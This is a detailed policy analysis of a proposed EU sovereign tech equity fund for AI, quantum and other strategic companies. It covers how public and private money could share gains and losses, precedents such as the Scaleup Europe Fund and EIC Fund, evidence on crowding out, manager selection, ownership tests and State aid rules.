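In November, fourteen institutions said they intended to channel more than €8 billion towards growing technology companies. With a 20% public share, this fund alone would need about five times that sum from private investors. Even with an 80% public share, it would need more private money than the institutions have so far mentioned for all such investment vehicles combined. That 80% share would be €40 billion, almost four-fifths of the digital part of the proposed Competitiveness Fund, so the EU budget could not realistically supply it alone.

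The public share could also rise unintentionally after the launch if private investment falls short. In 2018 the Commission set a goal of €20 billion a year of public and private investment in artificial intelligence. Its own monitoring service put the 2019 total at €7.9 billion to €9 billion, or 40% to 45% of the goal, as Gupta notes. If STEF planned for €10 billion of public and €40 billion of private money but raised only that proportion of the private money, it would have €26 billion to €28 billion, more than a third of it public. The Commission would then have to accept a smaller fund or ask governments to make up the difference.

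### Private money inside the fund and beside it

Private investors can put money into STEF itself or buy shares in the same companies at the same time as STEF. A headline total can include either kind of investment.

If a fund has €10 billion, all of it public, and pays a fifth of every funding round it joins, other investors pay the remaining €40 billion. The Commission could describe the result as a €50 billion programme, but the fund itself would have only €10 billion to spend. With each investment limited to 6% of the fund's capital, its largest would be €600 million, compared with €3 billion if it had €50 billion of its own.

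Officials seem to have both kinds of private money in mind. According to GeekRadar's paraphrase of the Commission's FAQ, private investors could co-own the fund. The EU also hopes that STEF's investments will prompt other investors to follow, presumably by buying their own shares, according to Kommersant's account of a Financial Times article. Counting both kinds would produce a very large multiplier. If public money makes up 20% of the fund and the fund provides 20% of each round, every public euro is accompanied by €24 of other money, and officials could claim a multiplier of 25.

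Investors in the fund pay its manager, accept the manager's choices and leave their money there for years, but they are covered by any protection against losses. Those who invest alongside it choose each company themselves and bear their own losses. A pension fund without technology specialists would probably prefer to invest through the fund. A company such as ASML, which wanted a stake in Mistral in particular, has little reason to do so.

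### Four ways to share gains and losses

When public and private investors invest on equal terms (pari passu), they share gains and losses in proportion to what they put in. Public first-loss capital absorbs losses before any private investor loses anything. Under a capped public return, the public side shares losses on equal terms but stops receiving money once it has earned an agreed multiple of its investment, and the rest goes to private investors. A guarantee commits the public side to repaying part of what private investors lose. The EU budget might separately give the European Investment Bank a guarantee, but that guarantee would divide losses between two public bodies.

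In this example, public bodies invest €20 billion and private investors €30 billion. The cap is 1.25 times the public investment, or €25 billion, and the guarantee covers half of private losses. The table shows what each side receives at three levels of total proceeds, before fees.

| Terms | Stakes bring in €10 billion | Stakes bring in €30 billion | Stakes bring in €100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
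| Equal terms | Public €4 billion, private €6 billion | Public €12 billion, private €18 billion | Public €40 billion, private €60 billion |
| Public first-loss | Public nothing, private €10 billion | Public nothing, private €30 billion | Public €40 billion, private €60 billion |
| Capped public return | Public €4 billion, private €6 billion | Public €12 billion, private €18 billion | Public €25 billion, private €75 billion |
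| Guarantee | Public pays a further €8 billion, private €18 billion | Public €6 billion, private €24 billion | Public €40 billion, private €60 billion |

If the fund ends up worth €30 billion, taxpayers lose everything they put in under the first-loss arrangement, while private investors get all their money back. The guarantee costs the public less in that case, but it is the only one of the four arrangements that can cost the public more than its original €20 billion.

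The cap can be the most expensive of the four arrangements for the public side, even though it costs nothing when the fund does badly and still lets a government announce a profit of 25%. If proceeds of €30 billion and €100 billion are equally likely, the public side receives €26 billion on average under equal terms, €23 billion with the guarantee, €20 billion with first-loss capital and €18.5 billion with the cap. If the bad result is three times as likely as the good one, the public side receives only €10 billion on average with first-loss capital, against about €15 billion with the cap. The public side should therefore worry more about giving away gains if it expects a few spectacular successes, and more about covering losses if it expects mediocre results.

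The terms also change what private investors want from the manager. Suppose the manager can choose between a cautious portfolio that will bring in €55 billion and a gamble that will bring in either €30 billion or €70 billion with equal probability. The gamble is worse for the fund as a whole, because its average is €50 billion. Private investors would receive €33 billion from the cautious portfolio under any of the four arrangements. From the gamble they would receive, on average:

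- €30 billion on equal terms
- €31.5 billion under the cap
- €33 billion with the guarantee
- €36 billion with public first-loss capital

Only first-loss capital makes the gamble attractive to private investors. The guarantee leaves them indifferent to it. A manager who is paid from private investors' profits, or who hopes to raise the next fund from them, would have the same incentive to gamble. Paying the manager from the whole fund's profits or shrinking the first-loss layer would weaken that incentive.

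Earlier programmes partly support this. In 1975 a group of German banks set up a venture capital company, and the federal government promised to cover up to 75% of its losses. Becker and Hellmann's *The Genesis of Venture Capital* (2003) found that the company performed dismally. The guarantee was only one of its problems. Founders could also buy back their shares cheaply, which left the company with the failures. Israel's Yozma programme of 1993 did much better by giving up gains to private investors. The government invested in ten private funds and let their other investors buy out its share within five years at cost plus interest, and most did. Its investment in those funds was about $80 million, and Israel had almost no venture capital to displace.

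EU state aid rules already favour the same approach in national schemes that support smaller companies. The block exemption, which lets governments run such schemes without asking the Commission first, prefers uneven profit sharing to loss protection and limits the public first loss to 25% of the investment, compared with 40% for the €20 billion first-loss layer in the example. Those rules wouldn't directly govern a fund making investments of over €300 million, but the Commission would find it awkward to offer loss protection on a much larger scale after discouraging it in small schemes.

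Equal terms are the easiest to defend to taxpayers and the least likely to add to national deficits, but they give private investors no new reason to join. If pension funds have avoided large European technology deals because the expected returns are too low, investing on the same terms as a government doesn't raise those returns. STEF would have to offer something else, such as access to good deals or a way to share risks too large for any single investor.

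### What private investors would need

Pension funds compare any new investment with the listed shares they could buy instead. If a pension fund expects 7% a year from the stock market, money locked away for ten years has to roughly double to match it. In the worked example, private investors on equal terms with public ones get that return only if the stakes bring in about €100 billion. They would normally want more than that return to compensate for the extra risk. CEPS observes that investors in quantum technology wait for credible revenue prospects before they commit to larger rounds, and better terms inside a fund would not create that revenue.

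Management fees reduce investors' returns. Private equity managers have traditionally charged about 2% of capital a year plus a fifth of the profits. On €30 billion of private money, 2% is €600 million a year, or €6 billion over a decade. A fund of this size could negotiate much lower fees, as large investors usually do, but if STEF worked as a fund of funds, investors would pay two sets of managers.

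How long investors' money would be tied up also matters. An ordinary venture fund lasts about ten years, often with extensions, and officials want STEF to hold its stakes for longer than existing schemes. A traditional pension fund with payments due in 2060 can wait that long, but a scheme whose members may switch between investments at short notice cannot easily hold an asset it can't sell. The Brussels Times reported that September's investor pact includes a platform meant to offer "pathways to exit", although it's unclear who would buy. STEF could let investors sell their shares in the fund to one another at set dates, but sellers would probably have to accept a discount.

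Insurers must also hold their own capital against the shares they buy. Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, requires roughly €49 for every €100 of unlisted shares, before adjustments for market conditions and diversification. The requirement falls to €22 for long-term holdings that meet certain conditions. Changes that apply from January 2027 should make those conditions easier to meet, so a fund designed to meet them could more than halve the capital that insurers tie up. Most pension funds don't face this kind of requirement.

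EU rules let banks hold a quarter of the usual capital against shares they buy under a public programme, up to a limit, but only if the programme includes a significant subsidy or guarantee and some government oversight. Banks may therefore want more public involvement in STEF, while other investors want less.

Political direction is hard to price, but there is good evidence that investors care about it. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran an experiment with venture capital and private equity firms in China. They showed the firms profiles of possible investors with randomly assigned features and promised to use the firms' answers to match them with real investors. The average firm disliked investors with government ties, the best-performing firms disliked them most, and interference in decisions seemed to be the main reason. A Chinese local government has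 more ways to interfere than the European Commission, so the dislike is probably weaker in Europe. Still, if the best managers and companies are the most reluctant to take public money, a fund that promises too little independence will have to invest in weaker ones.

Corporate investors often want early access to a technology, a supply agreement or a seat on the board, and a small share of a large fund gives them none of these. They would also hesitate to put money into a fund that might back a competitor. They would probably invest most of their money directly in individual companies alongside STEF, which is another reason to read any promised total carefully.

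### The Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the nearest precedent for STEF because private investors put money into the fund itself. The Commission designed it to be "market-based, privately managed and privately co-financed", in the words of the announcement reproduced by Holland High Tech.

In October 2025 PE Insights, citing Bloomberg, reported that the fund had commitments of €3 billion from investors and another €1 billion from the European Innovation Council, leaving €1 billion to raise for a €5 billion fund. On those figures the EU would supply 20% of the money, the same share as in the second row of the first table. The total public share is higher because the Danish state owns EIFO, one of the founding investors.

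The Commission has named the founding investors but has not published what each of them put in. Apart from EIFO, the August 2026 list consists of:

- Novo Holdings, which manages the wealth of the Novo Nordisk Foundation
- the Spanish investment company CriteriaCaixa and Santander, through its venture firm Mouro Capital
- Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, with two Italian foundations
- APG, investing for the Dutch pension fund ABP
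- Wallenberg Investments of Sweden and the German insurer Allianz

Foundations and family holding companies are prominent among the private investors. They can hold investments for decades, few rules limit what they buy, and some have a public purpose of their own. One pension investor, APG, and one insurer, Allianz, have also joined. Their participation is more encouraging for STEF, because pension funds and insurers together have far more money than foundations and family holding companies.

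Raising the money has taken longer than the early reports implied. The €3 billion was reportedly secured in October 2025, but according to the same report, several of the investors were still in discussions. Digital Watch's *European Commission backs €5 billion fund for AI and deep tech* reported that investors were still going through their approval processes in May 2026. The European Commission acknowledged that it was still raising money to reach the €5 billion target when it completed the legal steps in August. PE Insights had reported that the European Investment Bank was considering joining, but the bank isn't on the August list.

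The Scaleup Europe Fund started investing roughly half a year late. *EU plans new Scaleup Europe Fund for AI and quantum tech* (Gülen, 2025) had described the plan by late May 2025, as a privately managed fund for companies that needed more than €100 million. In October the Commission was aiming for first investments in spring 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025). But the call for a manager closed only in February 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU selects EQT to manage €5b scaleup fund for deep tech growth* noted, and the fund began investing that autumn. About sixteen months from plan to first investment is still quick by EU standards, and was possible partly because the Commission already had a legal vehicle, the European Innovation Council Fund, and money from the current research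 budget, neither of which STEF has yet.

The €25 billion is still only a hope. Stanciuc repeated it in November 2026 in much the same form as PE Insights had a year earlier, and the Commission has announced no date, new investors or further EU contribution. If the EU kept a 20% share, it would have to contribute another €4 billion, and the other investors would have to contribute €20 billion in total. STEF would be seeking tens of billions more from many of the same institutions at about the same time.

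### The European Tech Champions Initiative

The European Tech Champions Initiative was instead set up as a fund of funds. Its initial €3.75 billion was all public money, from the European Investment Bank Group and five member states, according to Research Professional News' *European Investment Bank and member states commit €3.75 billion*. The Brussels Times reports six member states, probably because the Netherlands joined later.

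In its first three years the initiative backed 15 "mega-funds" and, through them, 47 growing companies, 15 of them worth more than $1 billion. These are respectable numbers for a new programme, but they don't measure how much private money it attracted. If the 15 funds averaged €1 billion, which is only an assumption, they would hold €15 billion, four times the initiative's starting capital. Some of that money would have come without the initiative, because a manager who can raise a fund of €1 billion usually has a record that appeals to private investors. The number of valuable companies is also weak evidence of the initiative's effect, because funds of this size look for companies that are already doing well.

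Its successor, with a €15 billion target, is a better test because private institutions can invest in it directly. The €20 billion in headlines about September's investor pact is this target plus the Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion. Even if the fourteen institutions put all the money they are considering into the successor, on top of roughly €2 billion from member states, it would reach about two-thirds of its target. Those institutions are also considering other European funds.

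A fund of funds attracts private money at two levels and spares the EU from picking companies, but it splits its money among separate funds. A venture fund of €1 billion will rarely put more than €100 million into one company, so even fifteen of them acting separately would struggle to make the investments above €300 million that officials say are missing. STEF could copy the way the initiative brings in private money, but it would have to invest directly to fill that gap.

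### Evidence on crowding in and crowding out

Researchers have studied for more than twenty years whether government venture capital (funds that a government owns or supports) adds to private investment or replaces it. The answers differ by programme, and much of the difference seems to come from how the public money is invested.

The broadest study, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), supports combining public and private investment. It used a commercial database covering about 20,000 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Companies with both government and private backers raised more money in total than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only government backers. They were also more likely to be listed on a stock market or sold, largely because they had raised more.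 Markets with more government venture capital had more venture-backed companies and more money per company, which would be unlikely if public money simply replaced private money. However, government funds may choose companies and markets that are already promising, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

A 2010 working paper by the same researchers is more relevant to the choice between 20%, 40% and 80%. It found that companies that got a moderate share of their funding from governments did better than those financed only privately, while companies that got a large share did worse. This finding isn't among the main results of the 2015 article, so it deserves less weight. It also concerns the public share of each company's funding, which STEF could keep low by requiring private co-investors, even if the fund itself were mostly public.

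The clearest warning comes from Canada, where governments from the 1980s gave people tax credits for investing in venture funds sponsored by trade unions. In *Crowding Out Private Equity*, Cumming and MacIntosh (2006) compared venture investment across provinces and years from 1977 to 2001. They concluded that these funds had displaced so much other investment that Canada may have ended up with less venture capital overall.

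The researchers' explanation is that the tax credit, commonly 30% of the amount invested, let the funds' investors profit even when results were poor, so the funds could outbid others for good companies. The funds also had deadlines for investing their money. As prices rose and expected returns fell, pension funds and private managers withdrew. A capped public return or first-loss capital could have a similar effect in STEF by letting the fund's private investors profit at prices that unsubsidised investors would refuse.

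In 2019, the European Court of Auditors reported on the EU's centrally managed support for venture capital, most of which goes through the European Investment Fund. The auditors found that the Commission had kept increasing its support without fully assessing what the market needed or could absorb. They also found that, after two decades of such programmes, the Commission had too little data to demonstrate their effect. This lack of evidence is a poor basis for a programme many times larger. The audit covered management and did not estimate how much private investment the public money had crowded in.

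Newer studies mostly show that public investors do better when they invest alongside private ones. Cumming, Grilli and Murtinu (2017) studied investments in young European technology companies and found that mixed groups of private and government funds were more likely to achieve a successful sale or listing than private funds alone, and that government funds investing alone did worse than private ones. Bai, Bernstein, Dev and Lerner (2021) collected data on 755 government programmes around the world and found that they tended to work closely with private investors. The programmes' combined yearly budgets were about as large as all venture capital investment worldwide, so public money is a normal part of this market in most countries, including those with strong private investors.

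The most convincing measurement comes from Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), which studied small American energy companies that applied for federal grants. Howell compared companies ranked just high enough to win with those ranked just below the cutoff. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the difference between them can reasonably count as the effect of the award. A grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from around 10% to around 19%, which Howell attributes to the prototypes the money paid for. The programme's later awards, of about $1 million, had no comparable effect on venture funding.

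### How far the findings apply to very large deals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from investments of a few million euros or less. STEF's smallest investment might be a hundred times larger.

Some of the reasons that public investment crowds in private money probably weaken as deals get larger. A small public investment can pay for a first prototype or show private investors that somebody has examined an unknown company. A company looking for €500 million has usually passed that stage, and large investors can afford to examine it themselves. A large public investment can still attract private money by filling a funding gap. If a quantum company needs €1 billion for a factory and private investors will provide only €600 million, STEF's €400 million could bring in that €600 million by making the project possible. No study of small deals measures this effect, which may be the main one for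 STEF.

The Canadian mechanism, by contrast, could become stronger. €50 billion over seven years is about €7 billion a year, enough for more than twenty investments of €300 million annually. This yearly total is over six times what EU quantum companies raised in 2025, according to Stanciuc's figures. Few companies are large enough to take such sums, so sellers would soon learn that a public buyer had money to spend.

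Suppose private investors would pay €1 billion for 20% of a company, valuing it at €5 billion including the new money. If competition from STEF pushes that valuation to €6 billion, the same €1 billion buys only 16.7%. If someone later acquires the company for €10 billion, the investors get €1.67 billion instead of €2 billion, and the founders and earlier shareholders keep the difference. A few deals like this wouldn't deter investors, but a pension fund that expected them routinely would invest elsewhere. STEF could limit the damage by letting private investors set the price and never providing more than a minority of a round, but then it couldn't rescue a company that no private investor wanted.

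The studies also treat all private money alike, whereas the Commission cares where it comes from. If STEF replaces an American fund in a French AI company's next round, an economist would record crowding out because the company raises no more than before. A Commission official might call the same deal a success because ownership stays in Europe. Both would be right, but taxpayers would be paying for European control of the company rather than for extra investment. The Commission could distinguish deals that add investment from those that only change who owns the company by recording which investors had made offers before STEF joined each deal and where they came from.

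## Choosing the manager and the eligible companies

The Commission has not named a manager for STEF or said who will decide which companies get the money. It wants to set the fund up "swiftly" with the EIB Group and governments, according to EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026).

This is also unclear from published accounts of the Quantum Act. The Act would create a Quantum Strategy Board to coordinate EU and national programmes, and it would put quantum research and infrastructure under EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's public supercomputers, but neither would run STEF. Under the Act, projects that are ready for the market could also be named "strategic projects", which Stanciuc reports would give them easier access to EU funding for scaling up production. The Act's passage on STEF also uses "strategic" to describe the companies and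 projects to be financed. If the label helps a company get money from STEF, whoever awards the label will have some influence over the fund, even if somebody else makes the investments.

### Who could take the investment decisions

There are four main candidates. The ratings in this table are judgements based on how similar bodies have worked.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Skill | Accountability | Exposure to political pressure |
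|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Slow, because several departments must agree | Few staff with investment experience | Direct, to Parliament and the EU's auditors | High |
| EIB Group | Moderate | Strong in lending and choosing funds, weaker in very large direct stakes | To the governments that own it | Moderate, since every government has a seat on the bank's board |
| Private manager | Fast once appointed | Strongest in negotiating deals | Mostly through its contract | Lowest |
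| New public body | Slowest to start | Would have to recruit | Whatever its founding law requires | Depends on who appoints its board |

A new body can take years to set up. Member states adopted EuroHPC's founding regulation in September 2018, but EuroHPC became independent of the Commission only in September 2020. The Commission ran it in the meantime, which works for ordering supercomputers but would be awkward for buying shares. A new investment body would also have to compete with private funds for staff, and public pay scales make that difficult.

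The EIB Group already has the staff and could start sooner. CEPS suggested a similar route for its quantum fund, which it would place inside InvestEU, where the group and other public banks choose what to finance. But the group is used to lending, where the best possible outcome is full repayment. An equity investor has to accept many failures for a few large gains, and a bank that guards its credit rating may be reluctant to do that.

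A private manager would have the most relevant experience, although hardly any have run a fund this large. The private equity firm CVC raised €26 billion in 2023, a record for a buyout fund but only about half of STEF's planned size. SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which invested in technology companies, raised almost $100 billion in 2017, some $60 billion of it from state investors in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. Private managers can become careless when they have too much money to invest. SoftBank invested heavily in the office-rental company WeWork, which it valued at $47 billion in early 2019, and WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

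STEF could reduce that risk by dividing its capital among several managers. But if it split the money equally among five, each could invest only a fifth as much in one company as a single manager could. If officials want larger investments in each company, they will have to give one manager more power.

### The European Innovation Council Fund

The EU has already tried involving the Commission in decisions about buying shares in startups. In June 2020 it created the European Innovation Council Fund (EIC Fund), a Luxembourg investment fund that would take stakes in startups the European Innovation Council had also chosen for grants. The first investments, announced in January 2021, totalled about €178 million for 42 companies. Each company was to receive between €500,000 and €15 million, usually for 10% to 25% of its shares. CorWave, a French maker of heart pumps, was the first to receive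 money.

In March 2021 the European Innovation Council became a full programme with about €10 billion for seven years, but Commission departments disagreed about whether the Commission should own shares and make investment decisions itself. A large shareholder may have to vote on replacing a chief executive or refuse more money to a company close to bankruptcy. The Commission would also have been part-owner of companies whose markets it regulates, and governments could have complained to it whenever it turned down one of their startups.

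The programme's juries kept selecting companies during the dispute, choosing 65 in October 2021 and another 99 that December for grants and equity worth a total of about €990 million. Grants could go ahead, but new equity investments had to wait until September 2022, when Alter Domus, a fund administration company, took over as external manager with the EIB as adviser. By then the October winners had been waiting eleven months, and most still had to go through financial checks and negotiate terms. Startups often raise only enough money for about eighteen months, so a wait like that can use up most of their cash. It also delays private investors who planned to invest in the same round.

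In November 2022 the European Parliament criticised the delays and called for a more independent European Innovation Council. The new structure reduced the Commission's role in individual deals but lengthened the process. A jury selects a company, the EIB examines it and Alter Domus decides whether to invest, so a company the jury selects can still get no equity.

The fund has done better since. By the end of 2023 it had signed investments in more than 100 companies, and the Commission says each euro has attracted more than three from other investors. That ratio doesn't show how many of those investors would have invested without the fund. The maximum investment has since doubled to €30 million, and companies seeking the larger amounts need a private investor to commit at least a fifth of the funding round. It will take years to find out whether the fund chose good companies, because few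 of its investments are old enough to sell.

The delay came from selecting companies before deciding who could approve the investments. STEF could avoid that by appointing its manager before it invites applications. It would also have to decide in advance who can overrule the manager, because governments will take more interest in a €500 million investment than in a €5 million one.

### How EQT came to run the Scaleup Europe Fund

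The Commission's final plan for its next equity fund, the Scaleup Europe Fund, placed it within the EIC Fund but gave it a private manager. In May 2025, the research policy news service Science|Business reported that an early draft had the Commission working directly with the EIB. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner responsible for startups and research, said the fund would be "profit making".

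The Commission and the other founding investors agreed to find a manager through a public call. In May 2026 the EIC Fund's board selected Stockholm-based EQT as the preferred manager and investment adviser. Digital Watch reports that the criteria were investment expertise, the ability to raise money and experience in building up technology companies. The fund was still short of its target, so there was good reason to require the ability to raise money. That criterion favours large firms that pension funds already know, and a small quantum computing specialist would have struggled to meet it.

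Digital Watch's account of the decision does not mention EQT's fee, its share of the profits or the grounds on which investors could dismiss it. These terms determine which companies a manager has an incentive to choose, but they may not have been final, because the Commission announced its choice of EQT before the legal agreements were complete.

Private equity managers usually take a fifth of the profits, but often only once returns pass a minimum, commonly 8% a year. Suppose a manager on these terms can invest €300 million for seven years in either a quantum-chip factory likely to return 5% a year or a software company likely to return 12%. The table shows what the manager would earn from each, simplified so that the manager shares only in gains above the minimum. The example does not use EQT's terms.

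| Investment | Value after seven years | Value needed to earn a profit share | Manager's profit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-chip factory | €422 million | €514 million | Nothing |
| Software company | €663 million | €514 million | €30 million |

The manager would choose the software company, even if Europe already had plenty of software companies and no other quantum-chip factory. Supporters of private management would reply that the manager should choose this way, because pension funds want a return and the EU can support the factory openly with a grant. That is a good argument for the Scaleup Europe Fund but a weaker one for STEF, because officials have justified STEF partly by its willingness to take risks that others avoid.

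A private manager can also have conflicts of interest. EQT runs its own venture and growth funds, which may want to invest in the same companies as the fund it manages for the EU, or sell that fund shares they already hold. Wallenberg Investments, one of the founding investors, belongs to the same group of Swedish foundations that controls Investor AB, a large shareholder in EQT. This does not show that anyone influenced the selection improperly, and the EIC Fund's board made the formal choice. The usual protections are independent valuations, written rules for dividing deals between funds, and a requirement that a committee of investors with no stake in the matter approve any transaction between the manager's funds. Publishing these rules would let outsiders judge whether they are strict enough.

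Another objection is that a private firm doesn't answer to voters. Members of the European Parliament can question a commissioner about a failed investment, but EQT can cite commercial confidentiality. However, the European Court of Auditors can follow EU money to whoever manages it, and the Commission, as an investor, can demand regular reports. These checks mostly come after an investment decision, which suits a fund that is meant to be independent, provided the Commission has set clear goals beforehand.

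EQT's selection is only a partial model for STEF. EQT's fund has barely started investing, so it has no record to judge, and the EU provides a minority of its money. If STEF is mostly publicly funded, taxpayers will have a stronger claim to know how the manager earns its pay and why it chose one company over another.

### Which technologies and companies could qualify

According to GeekRadar, the Commission's FAQ lists semiconductors, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, biotechnology and quantum technology as fields STEF could finance. EUbusiness says the fund would also help pay for measures in the Commission's June package on technological sovereignty, which also covers cloud computing. Besides equity, the fund would offer "similar types of financing", which could include loans that convert into shares.

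The list is not final, and it is debatable which companies it covers. Bluefors, a Finnish company, makes refrigerators that keep quantum computers close to absolute zero. It does not build the computers, but many of them could not run without such equipment. So many companies now use AI that the AI category could include almost any software firm. If STEF asked which foreign supplier Europe would depend on without each company, it could include Bluefors and still turn down most companies that merely use AI.

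Eligibility rules can also exclude young companies. Anna Handschuh, who runs the advisory firm Future Affairs Consulting, criticised the plan for the Scaleup Europe Fund because companies might need EU market approval before they could get money. Approval can take years, particularly for medical products, and Handschuh told Science|Business that by then "they will have left the EU". STEF could lower this risk by releasing money in stages as a company completes its tests.

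The size of STEF's investments would exclude far more companies than its list of technologies would. All the money EU quantum startups raised in 2025 would cover fewer than four investments of €300 million. If STEF made no smaller investments, it might find only a handful of suitable quantum companies in its early years. A lower minimum would make more of them eligible, but STEF would then compete with the Scaleup Europe Fund.

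### What counts as an EU-controlled company

The Quantum Act limits public purchases of quantum technology from companies controlled by anyone from outside the EU. Stanciuc notes that this would include the European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups. The limits also cover subcontractors, and the Commission could require buyers to get certain critical parts only from EU-controlled suppliers.

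Stanciuc, GeekRadar and Le Monde Informatique all describe this as a rule for public procurement (purchases by public bodies), and none of them applies it to STEF. Their accounts therefore don't establish that a company must pass the test to receive an investment. The Commission may adopt the same test, or a different one, when it publishes the fund's rules. There is a precedent in InvestEU, another EU programme, which restricts foreign-controlled companies in some sensitive fields, including defence and space. Even if the procurement rule does not formally apply to STEF, it could influence the fund's choices, because a company that cannot sell quantum computers to European governments would be a less attractive investment.

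EU law usually defines control as the power to exercise decisive influence over a company, alone or together with others. A majority of the votes normally gives that power, but so can a right to veto the budget or choose the management. If the Quantum Act follows this approach, the nationality of most shareholders won't be enough to establish who controls a company.

A company's European founders might own 30% of the shares, while five unrelated American funds own 14% each. If every share has one vote, no fund controls the company alone. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each, the founders have 81% of the votes and appear to control the company. But the funds might control it jointly if they have agreed to vote together or if each can veto the budget. Lawyers would have to read the shareholder agreement, and a new funding round could change the result. The test also depends on citizenship,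 so the final text ought to settle how to treat a founder who is both a French and an American citizen.

A Dutch-registered parent company could pass the test if Europeans control it, even if most of its staff work in California, but it would fail if it belonged to an American group. The test would therefore be a poor way to keep jobs and research in Europe. If the Commission wants STEF to do that, it will need separate conditions on where a company has its head office, laboratories or factories.

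A British or Swiss company would normally fail the ownership test, because its owners are outside the EU. The Act makes an exception for approved partners, and Le Monde Informatique, citing Reuters, reports that suppliers from countries with reciprocal agreements could take part in tenders. Such an agreement might not cover investment. Britain, for example, rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024, but British companies still cannot receive equity from the EIC Fund. An agreement also might not help a British or Swiss company with an American owner. In 2025 the American quantum company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics in Britain and a controlling stake in ID Quantique in Switzerland, so neither would pass a test based on ultimate ownership.

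Requiring companies to be under European control before STEF invests would exclude those it might want to bring back under European control. If an American fund owns 55% of a French chip designer, STEF could buy enough of the fund's shares to end its control, but only if the rules consider who owns the company after the deal. The money would go to the American fund rather than to the company, unless the company issued new shares. Officials would need to decide whether a change of owner is worth paying for when the company gets no new money to invest.

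### When an investment is State aid

EU law generally forbids member states from giving selected companies an advantage that distorts competition, unless the Commission approves it or an exemption applies. Lawyers call this State aid. A public investment in shares isn't automatically aid, because the state gets something in return. The assessment runs roughly as follows:

1. Does the money come from a member state, and did the state have a part in the decision? Money from a national public bank usually counts as state money, but ownership of the bank does not by itself prove that the government made the choice.
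2. Does the company get better terms than the market would offer? If a private investor in the same position would have accepted the terms, there is no advantage and therefore no aid.
3. Does the advantage go to particular companies and threaten to affect competition and trade between member states? For a large technology company that sells across Europe, the answer is almost always yes.
4. If all of this applies, does an exemption cover the aid? If not, the government must notify the Commission and wait for approval before it pays.

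A government can most easily show that its terms are normal by investing at the same time as private investors, at the same price and with the same rights. The private share has to be significant, and the Commission treats 30% as enough in its guidelines on risk finance. Without private investors, a government can commission a valuation before it invests, but a competitor can dispute a valuation more easily than a price that others have paid.

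Suppose private investors buy shares in a company at a price that values it at €5 billion, while a national public bank pays €400 million for the same type of shares at a €6 billion valuation. At the private investors' price, the bank's shares would have cost only €333 million, so the company has received an advantage of about €67 million. If the Commission finds that this advantage was unlawful aid, it has up to ten years from when the aid was granted to order the state to recover it with interest. That risk alone could deter private investors from joining the same round.

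The block exemption for risk finance would rarely help, because it limits each company to a total of €16.5 million, far less than a single €300 million investment. A government that offered better-than-market terms in such a deal would need individual approval or a scheme that the Commission had already cleared. Either could take months, and the other investors might not wait.

State aid rules do not apply directly when the Commission or the EIB Group awards EU money without giving national authorities any choice in how to use it, because the money is then not a state resource. The EU's financial rules still require EU investments to avoid distorting competition and to be consistent with State aid policy. World Trade Organization rules on subsidies can also apply, whichever public body pays.

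| Who decides | Normal market terms | Better than market terms |
|---|---|---|
| A member state or its public bank | No aid | Aid, which needs approval or an exemption |
| An EU body, using only EU money | No aid | Not State aid, but the EU's financial rules still apply |
| An EU body, using national money as well | No aid | Depends on how much control governments keep |

The last row is the most relevant to STEF because officials expect member states to contribute. If Germany paid into a common pool and had no say in its use, the pool would look more like an EU fund. If Germany could insist that its contribution went to German companies, that contribution would look like German aid. A government that directs its own money therefore takes on more legal risk. This gives the Commission a useful argument for an independent manager, although a finance minister may still prefer to keep control.

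Aid can also go to someone other than the company. Private investors receive an advantage if public money covers their losses, so the first-loss arrangements that would attract private money to STEF could need approval even when the fund pays an ordinary price for the shares it buys. A manager receives an advantage if it earns more than the normal fee. A competitive selection like the one EQT went through is the usual way to show that a fee is normal.

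### Picking winners

Any fund that makes a few very large investments has to favour some companies over their rivals. This is difficult in quantum computing because engineers still disagree about what the machines should be made from. IQM in Finland uses superconducting circuits, Pasqal in France uses single atoms and Alpine Quantum Technologies in Austria uses electrically charged atoms. A fund could invest €300 million in each and still miss the approach that succeeds.

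Some officials think Europe has too many quantum companies. One EU official called for consolidation at a European Parliament event in early September, according to The Next Web's *EU official calls for consolidation among Europe’s quantum startups* (2026). The argument is that small companies cannot afford the engineers and equipment that a large American rival can. STEF could encourage mergers by backing the combined company. But if it is still unclear which technical method will work best, merging companies that use different methods could end promising work too early. Governments that have paid for national champions would also resist. France has already put €500 million into a programme for its own quantum companies.

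Opponents of picking winners can point to Northvolt and Intel. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that politicians promoted as Europe's answer to Asian manufacturers, went bankrupt in March 2025. Germany's public development bank had lent it about €600 million, but private investors, including Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs, made the same mistake. Intel abandoned a chip factory in Magdeburg despite a German promise of almost €9.9 billion, as Gupta notes. Germany lost time and planning effort, but not the promised money.

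One success was the EIB's agreement in December 2019 to lend €50 million to BioNTech, a German biotechnology company that had no product on the market. A year later BioNTech had one of the first approved Covid vaccines. Gupta argues that the EU does best when it buys something itself, as it did with EuroHPC's supercomputers, and worst when its plans depend on private money. However, supercomputers are a fairly easy purchase because the buyer can specify how fast they must run, whereas no contract can specify that a startup will succeed.

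A few successes and failures cannot show whether public investors choose worse than private ones, since most venture investments disappoint. There is better evidence that politics can lead public investors to choose badly. Josh Lerner's *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999) followed more than 1,400 small American companies, some of which had won awards from a federal research programme. Over a decade, the winners grew much faster than similar companies without awards, but only in areas that already had a lot of venture capital. Lerner also described pressure to spread awards across the states. That pressure may explain the weak results elsewhere, but companies in those areas may also have struggled to find later investors. Either explanation is a reason not to give STEF national quotas.

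National quotas would hardly work with investments of this size. If €50 billion were split equally among the 27 countries, each would receive about €1.85 billion, enough for six investments of €300 million, and Malta would get as many as Germany. If the shares were proportional to the size of each economy, at least eight countries would receive too little for even one such investment, with Malta getting roughly €60 million.

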